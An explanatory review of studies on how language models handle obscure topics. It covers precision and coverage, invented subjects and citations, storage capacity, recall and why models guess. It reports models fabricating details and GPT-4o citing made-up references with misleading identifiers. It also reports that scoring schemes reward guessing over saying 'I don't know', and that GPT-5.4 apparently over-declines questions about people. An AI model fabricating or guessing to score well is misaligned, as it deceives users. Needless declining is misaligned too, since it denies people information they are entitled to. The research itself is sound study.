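GPT-5's odd result for the head may come from very few rivers. The average covers only 76, so one reference length that was ten times too short would add about 12 points. Wikidata may also have more mistakes about obscure rivers, but that can't explain most of the small models' errors in the tail, because GPT-5's lengths were much closer to Wikidata's. GPT-5 apparently avoided some of the difficulty by leaving out the length of at least 87 tail rivers for which Wikidata had one, since the comparison included 420 of its descriptions and 507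 of Qwen's. It therefore gave slightly less information about obscure rivers, even though its total number of claims barely changed.

The true difference between well-documented and poorly documented subjects may be larger than the measured one. The test excluded rivers with short English Wikipedia articles, and only 43% of the rivers with pages qualified. The ranking is also rough. For disasters, the highest correlation between any two measures of prominence was 0.68. Some subjects will therefore have been placed in the wrong tier, which tends to make the tiers look more alike.

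### Precise but incomplete answers

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured coverage, which Braslavski and colleagues did not. In *Beyond Questions*, they asked models to list everything they could about a subject as short statements, each giving one property and its value. A grader compared the statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, then checked how many of the facts in those sources appeared in the model's list.

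For one experiment, the researchers divided their subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and drew 200 from each group.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | coverage | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | coverage | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
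| Llama 4 Scout | precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | coverage | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's precision was almost the same for the most and least prominent subjects. The grader judged 1,000 statements in each group, few enough that chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. GPT-5.4's coverage, however, was more than a third lower for the least prominent subjects. DeepSeek V3.2's precision and coverage were both lower for these subjects. Llama 4 Scout covered so little of any subject that prominence hardly mattered.

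Coverage is measured against only the facts the researchers collected. When they gathered up to 200 web pages for a sample of subjects, the first 20 pages contained only 41% of the information in the full set. Some of the facts from web pages were wrong or off-topic. When the grader checked facts against the collected sources, it could confirm 91% of those from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from web pages. A model's coverage score falls when it leaves out a fact about the wrong subject, and searches for obscure names may return more such facts.

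A trial run on a single building, the Donald L. Conner House, produced both omissions and errors. Claude Opus 4.6's explanation contained only five statements and left out the architect, construction date and address. GPT-5.4's explanation contained more, but gave the wrong architect and location. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct architect, address and year, so the information was not too obscure for every model.

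### Subjects that don't exist

Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 subjects, including the Valdora Strait, an underground railway in Dresden and a National Archive of Future Events. These are the extreme case of obscurity, because nobody has documented them. The researchers instructed models to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know, so the ideal result was no statements.

| Model | Invented subjects described | Statements | Statements per subject described |
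|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | about 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | about 7 |

Llama 4 Scout described almost every invented subject but said little about each. DeepSeek V3.2 rejected more than half but wrote roughly 45 statements on each of the others, although the instructions suggested only 5 or 10 for a little-known subject. A long, detailed answer is therefore poor evidence that the subject is real.

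The test gives only a rough idea of how models treat real obscure subjects. Some of the names, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System, were absurd enough to reveal that the subject was fake. Others allow reasonable inferences. A model asked about an "iPhone 19 Pro" could guess that Apple makes it, and the test would count that guess as a fabrication. Models can also invent subjects themselves, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that some of their encyclopedia articles may be about such subjects.

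### More errors, or fewer statements?

GPT-5's precision fell by 24 points between well-known and obscure rivers in one study, while GPT-5.4's fell by less than 4 points in the other. Yet the amount of correct information shrank by a similar proportion. GPT-5 made about 22 supported claims about a well-known river and 14 about an obscure one, a fall of 39%. The number fell by 29% for disasters and 19% for cars. GPT-5.4's coverage fell by 37% from the most to the least prominent group. The main difference is that GPT-5 replaced most of the lost length with unsupported claims, whereas GPT-5.4 seems to have written less.

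One likely reason is that the instructions differed. Giordano and Razniewski told models that there might be 50 to 100 facts to list about a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 about a less popular one. Braslavski and colleagues asked for descriptions and don't report giving similar advice. When Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested numbers, larger ones reduced GPT-5.4's precision from 78% to between 71% and 73%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 69% to between 49% and 55%.

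GPT-5 itself also appears in *Beyond Questions*, in a comparison of successive OpenAI models on 200 subjects. Its combined score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, was 0.165. Precision for all the OpenAI models was between 75% and 88%. The coverage that would produce GPT-5's score can be worked out from the formula:

coverage = (0.165 × precision) ÷ (2 × precision − 0.165)

The result is about 9% at either end of the range. So in one study GPT-5 listed few facts, most of them supported, and in the other it wrote long descriptions with many unsupported claims. The subjects, graders and possibly the model's settings also differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's tendency to say less is not fixed.

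Other results also suggest that a model may return an empty list even when it could give some correct information. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. Its coverage rose from 17% to 31% at the higher setting, while its precision fell from 85% to 77%. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 subjects in each of nine other categories, such as plants or events. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it cautious about people.

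Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Giordano and Razniewski used a larger grader and searched the web, so they had a better chance of confirming true claims about obscure subjects. Even so, the grader disagreed with a human on 16 of 100 verdicts about precision. Their least prominent group also wasn't very obscure, because every subject needed at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. Counting Wikidata statements may also sort the same subjects quite differently from counting page views. A better comparison would give one model both sets of instructions for the same subjects and use one grader throughout, which neither study did.

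### Encyclopedia articles

Saeed and Razniewski's experiment with GPT-5 mini didn't show whether its articles were less accurate on more obscure subjects, because so many claims were undecided. Their comparison of GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B helps a little. They had each model build an encyclopedia from the same starting point, and compared about 120,000 articles from each. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. These shared subjects were better documented, with Wikipedia pages for 94% of a sample, compared with 71% to 72% of the subjects sampled from each model's collection.

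The next table includes only subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Model | Claims supported, shared subjects | Claims supported, model's own collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 10.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 8.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 14.6 points |

The grader checked all three models against the same Wikipedia pages on the shared subjects, so missing evidence alone can't explain why Llama's share of supported claims was 9.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini's. Contradicted claims account for only about 3 of those points, and undecided claims account for the rest. Llama more likely produced more false details than GPT-5 mini did, rather than more true details that Wikipedia leaves out. If so, some of the extra undecided claims about obscure subjects are probably also errors, at least for Llama, but this comparison can't establish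 how many.

Many undecided claims are true. The online version of Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia includes GPT-5 mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language-technology researchers. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided. A search of other vetted websites found support for five of those six.

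### Invented citations

Citations are easier to check than most claims, because publishers and libraries keep extensive records of published work. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders. From most to least well known and studied, these were depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). The researchers searched several databases for every citation and checked the relevant journal issue for any they couldn't find.

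| Disorder | Citations | Invented | Real, with errors | Real and fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

GPT-4o gave fewer citations for the less-studied disorders and invented a larger share of them. The errors in its real citations ranged from wrong page numbers to wrong titles, so some would only have slowed readers down. GPT-4o attached a digital object identifier, a permanent code that links to a publication, to 33 of the 35 invented citations. In 21 cases the code led to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have been deceived.

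For each disorder, the researchers generated one general review and one narrower review of treatments delivered online. The share of invented citations was higher in the narrower review for binge eating disorder (46% versus 17%) but lower for body dysmorphic disorder (24% versus 32%). With only one review of each kind per disorder, an unusual response could have had a large effect on either result. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review.

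All three disorders have a research literature, so none is very obscure, yet the proportion of invented citations was almost five times as high for the two less familiar ones. Errors can apparently become much more common well before a topic is very obscure. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may invent fewer citations.

### Differences between languages

A subject may be well documented in one language and barely mentioned in another. Braslavski and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, using only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page.

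| GPT-5's precision in Chinese | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 50% | 39% | 35% |
| Disasters | 45% | 47% | 39% |
| Cars | 45% | 41% | 40% |

All nine scores are lower than their English equivalents, but part of the difference comes from the grading. When the researchers ran the Chinese grader on translated claims that people had already checked in English, it put precision at 54%, while the people had put it at 62%. Giving the grader more Wikipedia pages made the problem worse, cutting GPT-5's overall score on rivers from 38% to 20%. The smaller drop from head to tail is also hard to interpret. The tiers are based on English page views, which have little to do with Chinese readers' interest in natural disasters, so the Chinese "tail" may include many disasters that are well documented in Chinese.

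Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated the effects of language and prominence more carefully. For each of nine languages, they chose 231 dead public figures, including writers, politicians and actors, with the same distribution of prominence in every group. They measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person. They then asked 12 small open models, in all nine languages, for each person's birth date, birthplace, citizenship and occupation.

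For birthplaces and occupations, the language of the question affected scores more than the language the person had used. Arabic questions produced the lowest scores on all four kinds of fact. Scores were highest in Italian for birthplaces, and in English or German for citizenship and birth dates. Asking in the person's own language didn't reliably help, and the models often did better on Arabic-speaking figures when the question was in English or German than in Arabic. The models rarely gave a fully correct birth date in any language (about 1% of the time).

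People associated with Arabic also had the lowest scores, despite being as prominent as the others by the researchers' measure. This may be because the measure counts the Wikipedia editions that have an article about a person, not the amount of text in them. Two writers may each have articles in 20 languages, but one may have thousands of pages about her in the languages that dominate a model's training data, while most writing about the other is in Arabic. The models were also small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and every person had articles in at least nine editions, so the results don't show how much language matters for larger models or for the many people with an article in only one language.

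## Why do models know less about obscure topics?

Explanations of obscure subjects contain more errors, fewer facts or both. One possible reason is that the model never stored the missing facts, because its weights have limited room or because the facts appeared too rarely in its training text. Another is that it stored them but can't produce them when asked. The difference matters to developers because a larger model helps most with facts that a smaller one never stored, while failed recall calls for better ways of using the weights a model already has. Whether a model invents an answer or declines when it can't produce a fact depends more on how developers train and score it than on either of these causes.

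### How much can a model store?

Researchers measure a model's storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so identifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies containing such dates. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or weight, so each birth date used the capacity of about eight parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

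A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The largest open models have more than 200 times as many parameters, so a lack of total storage space can't easily explain why they miss facts from Wikipedia.

However, the models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if those facts appeared 100 times, and by a factor of 1.3 if they appeared 1,000 times. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address labels a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss for facts that appeared 100 times from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Models may therefore know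 less about an obscure topic both because it appears rarely and because it appears on websites that they have not learned to treat as informative.

Some facts appear so rarely in training data that a model barely learns them. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and varied the number of times each person appeared from 1 to 256. Their small models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. Larger models probably need fewer appearances. Developers may not notice when a change in training makes models worse at learning rare facts. Switching to a number format that takes less compute meant that the models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to learn a fact, but it raised their average prediction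 error by only 2%.

### Overlapping facts

A language model represents whatever it is processing as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which is a direction in a space with that many dimensions. If every fact needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model could keep only a few thousand facts apart. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks can represent more features of the input than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, provided few are active at once. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading out one feature also picks up a little of the others.

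Smith and colleagues use superposition to explain why models have the most trouble with obscure facts. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. This overlap acts as background noise. A fact that appeared often in training produces a signal strong enough to stand out from the noise, but a rare fact may not. A larger model has less noise, so it can pick out the weaker signals of rarer facts. Smith and colleagues use this explanation to motivate their formula, and acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

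A fact may still be in the weights even when noise obscures it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) distinguish weak superposition, where a model represents only the most frequent features and they don't interfere, from strong superposition, where it represents all features but they overlap. They found that four families of open models matched the strong version. If the same is true of facts, a model may have some trace of an obscure fact that an ordinary question fails to bring out.

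### A formula for size and obscurity

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. SourceVerify, a checking service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, publication and identifier with online catalogues. Matches raised the reference's score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers then multiplied this score by the reference's relevance rating to get a quality value between 0 and 1.

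They fitted a curve to the results of 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P is the number of parameters in billions. The equation has no stated unit for P, but if P were the full count, even the smallest model would score almost 1 on every topic.

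For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, the sum in brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, which gives a quality of 0.58. For the same model and the topic of preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works, the sum is −1.77 and the quality is 0.15. The table gives the formula's predictions for three sizes of model.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Voter turnout (10,283 works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
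|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, having ten times as many works on a topic improves a model's references about as much as doubling the model's size. A model would need about 26 times as many parameters to do as well on rural school dropout as it does on climate change.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains only about 2 trillion of the difference. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both are far outside the size range of the 16 models. Changing the coefficient for model size by one standard error in either direction, with the others fixed, gives a range of 18 to 66 trillion.

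Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60), and size alone explains 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of similar size. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 averaged 0.32 and 0.05.

Models make different kinds of errors at different levels of accuracy. When accuracy is low, they repeat the same reference or author name with small changes. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years, and Qwen3 8B cited authors called Smith on all 24 topics. At moderate accuracy, models often cite a real work but get some details wrong. The share of fully verified references rose from 30% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Llama 3.1 405B. When accuracy is high, improvement slows because few errors remain.

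The citation counts of correctly recalled works also fit this account. The median was 2,419 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 806 for the larger one, and ten models from four families showed a similar trend. Small models apparently recall mainly famous works, while larger ones also recall some less cited works.

The study is correlational and covers only references, and S is an indirect measure of how often a topic appeared in training. The task also becomes harder as S falls. A model asked for ten references on climate change can choose from 1.2 million works, but ten works specifically about rural school dropout would be almost a third of those in OpenAlex.

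One author co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94% agreement. Every disagreement was over a real work that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, so it never passed an invented reference. If obscure works are harder to confirm, the scores for rare topics may be slightly too low.

The formula may also overstate the effect of obscurity on the best models. Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, had almost no correlation with S (0.02). It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, so its weakness may be limited to the rarest topics.

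Short questions give a similar result. Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* at seven levels of obscurity, including some about researchers whose work had only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Their accuracy depended more on their total number of parameters than on the number in use, as expected if storing more facts requires more parameters. Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, so improved training methods don't seem to have increased the number of facts stored per parameter.

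Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably made the effect of model size look stronger. The test also can't show whether a model lacked a fact or failed to recall it.

### Stored but out of reach

Calderon and colleagues designed a test called WikiProfile to separate those two failures. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. In two of the tasks, the model sees the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then either continues the text or answers a question about the fact. The model tries each task eight times and passes if more than half of the answers the grader can judge are right.

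A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of these two tasks. To know the fact, it must also pass four ordinary questions without the article. Two are direct questions with different wordings, and two are reversed questions about the same fact.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. Yet without reasoning first, such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts. The next table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of the pages.

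| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without reasoning, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Recalled with or without reasoning, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that Gemini encoded and could recall without reasoning, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. This 24-point gap would have shrunk by only 3 points if Gemini had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but by 20 points if it had recalled the rare facts it encoded as often as the popular ones.

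Small models more often lack a fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. In ten of the 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest versions of Gemma 3.

The definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each task 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% of the time for rare ones, whether or not it sees the article. If the results were independent, it would encode 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, a gap of 2 points, but know 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real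 distortion is smaller, but the two gaps are still not directly comparable.

The direct questions alone allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it still failed to recall about one in six. Changing the wording had no significant effect in any of the models, so the need to pass twice probably doesn't explain all of these failures.

Another possibility is that the article helps the model work out an answer it never stored. One passage names three former members of the band Friends Again and stops before naming Bobby Paterson, the bassist who formed Love and Money with them. A model that never stored his name can at least rule out the other three. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess, but some clues probably remain.

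### Wording and direction

Models often fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has read about the band Love and Money may be able to name its bassist, Bobby Paterson, but be unable to name the band when asked which one Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones.

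The difference largely disappeared when the models could choose from four options, and nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer. But recognising a name takes less information than producing one, so a weak or incomplete link could give the same result.

Obscure facts may be harder to recall partly because they appear in fewer wordings. A famous fact appears in many sentences, some of the form "A is B" and others "B is A", but an obscure one may appear in a single sentence that other websites copy. In an earlier paper also called *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effect of this kind of repetition. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about half of them and then asked it about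 the other half.

When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly after hundreds of repetitions, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It answered 96.6% correctly when it was trained on five biographies per person that stated the same facts in different words and in a different order.

The researchers then examined the model's internal state as it read. After training on fixed biographies, the model had linked a person's employer to the sentences that came before the employer's name rather than directly to the person, so it failed to answer questions that gave only the person's name. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still scored only 33%. After training on varied biographies, its internal state contained nearly all of a person's details as soon as it had read the name.

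Real models are probably less fragile, because they learn from far more varied text. In the same experiments, adding varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people with only one biography. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that restatements of a new fact and questions about it helped a model apply the fact much more than repeating a single statement did. Variety seems to matter as well as the number of appearances, and obscure subjects usually appear less often and in less varied text.

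### What reasoning recovers

Many recent models are trained to reason in writing before they answer. In WikiProfile, this reasoning let models recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Asking the Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, to think step by step made them less consistent, although they were more likely to get at least one of their eight attempts right.

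Reasoning helps models recall facts, even facts that need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models hard factual questions with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning still helped when each model had 100 attempts at a question, so it brought out answers that repeated attempts without reasoning seldom found.

Further tests on one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified two reasons why reasoning helped. One was extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The other was that recalling related facts made the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings and reached the right one. Across the tests, giving the model related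 facts from its earlier reasoning recovered most of the benefit, even with reasoning switched off and statements of the answer removed.

False related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the same questions, 41% of attempts ended in the right answer when all the intermediate facts were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. Reasoning may therefore be riskier for obscure subjects, because the facts related to them are often obscure too.

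Smith and colleagues found that, with reasoning, the average quality of references rose from 0.05 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for the 14B version and from 0.29 to 0.21 for the 32B version. The settings also differed in other ways, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

Reasoning can do little to help a model recall a fact it never stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning raised the trivia score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45% to 60%. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters gained 1 point, from 12% to 13%. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding correct trivia answers after reasoning, which raised its score to 70%. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, the same training raised its score only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The model had probably never stored most of those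 answers, or had stored them too weakly for reasoning to help.

### Which explanation fits better?

When the strongest models get facts from Wikipedia wrong, they seem to fail more often because they can't recall a fact than because they never stored it. Missing storage matters more for small models, and probably for facts that appear on only a few pages anywhere. WikiProfile can't measure how common missing storage is, because it was deliberately built from facts that models were likely to have stored, and even its least-read pages had opening paragraphs of at least 50 words. Li's questions include more obscure subjects, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify both the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

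The two explanations may also describe the same weakness. Under strong superposition, a model represents an obscure fact faintly, and that representation overlaps with many others. A question might fail to retrieve the fact, while the original passage or a few related facts might strengthen the signal enough to retrieve it. Smith and colleagues would attribute the failure to limited capacity and Calderon and colleagues to failed recall, and both would be partly right. A larger model would reduce the noise from overlap, and reasoning would strengthen the signal. This is a conjecture, because both groups studied the models' answers and not the overlap inside them.

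One comparison in Smith and colleagues' data suggests that access matters for references too. The original Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.64, while Hermes, a version with further training, scored 0.70. Such training is a poor way to add facts, so some of the improvement probably came from better use of facts the model already had.

A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train models of several sizes on ordinary text mixed with facts about invented people, as Lu and Zhang did. They would independently vary how often each fact appears and how many different wordings it appears in. They would then ask the models the same question with and without the original passage, using the same pass mark for both.

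If the models had failed to store rare facts, they would get those facts wrong even with the passage, and larger models would do better. If the problem were recall, the models would remember the facts when given the passage, and new wordings would help more than more copies of the old one. The researchers should also include passages about people who never appeared in training, to measure how often the passage reveals the answer. Lu and Zhang's existing results can't show which explanation is right, because their test prompts reused wording from the training text and people who appeared more often also had more varied biographies.

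An easier test could use existing models. Researchers could compare the models' answers to a direct question with their answers to the same question placed after the article's text. They could include articles about events after the models' training ended. If the text helped just as much with those events, much of what WikiProfile counts as encoding would be inference from clues in the text. If it helped only with earlier facts, the case for failed recall would be stronger.

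## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that never stored a fact, or can't recall it, may guess even when told to answer only if it knows. DeepSeek-V3 was given this instruction and asked three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements, even if its training text contains none. They add that later training could teach the model to decline instead, but that developers mostly compare models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

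### From generating statements to judging them

The first part of the argument links generating true statements to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Suppose that half of a pile of statements comes from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume is free of errors. The other half is a random sample of plausible errors. Any language model can sort the pile by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and the cut-off is a probability of 1 ÷ E, then:

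error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V ÷ E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates an error, and the sorting error is the share of the pile it sorts incorrectly. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output passes the cut-off and how often the training text does.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Each half of the pile counts equally, so twice the sorting error is the share of training text the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.
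2. Every accepted error has a probability above 1 ÷ E. If the model accepts a tenth of all the errors, it must therefore generate those errors more than a tenth of the time.
3. The share of training text that the model rejects is within δ of the share of its own output that falls below the cut-off. This output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid ones make up at most V ÷ E of everything it generates.

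Adding the two shares gives the formula. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V ÷ E is about half a percentage point. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of people and gives every date the same probability for the other 20%. It will reject the right dates for that 20%, so it misclassifies 10% of the pile. If it is calibrated, at least 19.5% of the birthdays it generates must be wrong.

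The model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but its output would then not resemble its training text, where people who mention a birthday usually give the date. Pretraining corrects such mismatches. If δ is not close to zero, the model can predict the text better by raising or lowering the probability of all the statements it accepts, so training pushes δ down. The result therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Errors are not inevitable for every system, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything.

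### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects errors about such facts to the number that appear only once in training. It draws on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Removing a random training example removes its fact from the data only if no other example contains that fact. The share of examples whose facts appear once, called the singleton rate, is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example would contain a new fact.

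Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can decline. With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the examples are singletons, a calibrated model's error rate for birthdays is at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. With fewer examples, the estimate is too uncertain to guarantee much.

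This links guessing to how prominent a subject is. Albert Einstein's birthday appears on thousands of pages, while an obscure person's may appear only in an obituary. The number of singletons indicates how many other facts were missing from the training data. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, because it may have memorised them. The formula gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can also fail to learn facts that appear several times in its training data, as Lu and Zhang's small models did.

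### Scoring that rewards guesses

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests scored answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, admitting ignorance might earn less than a fair answer containing invented details.

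They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Under this penalty, a model therefore scores best by answering only when its probability of being correct, p, is above the stated threshold, t.

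| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

Earlier tests also penalised wrong answers, but usually without telling the model the size of the penalty. Whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more then depends on the penalty, and neither can adjust to it. If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, one model can do well at every setting by answering fewer questions as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They want established tests to adopt penalties with stated thresholds,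 because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many popular ones that reward guessing.

The rule is harder to apply to explanations. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, although they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for open-ended answers. If an explanation makes 28 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 24% chance that all of them are. It makes more sense to apply the penalty to each claim separately and leave out any claim below the threshold.

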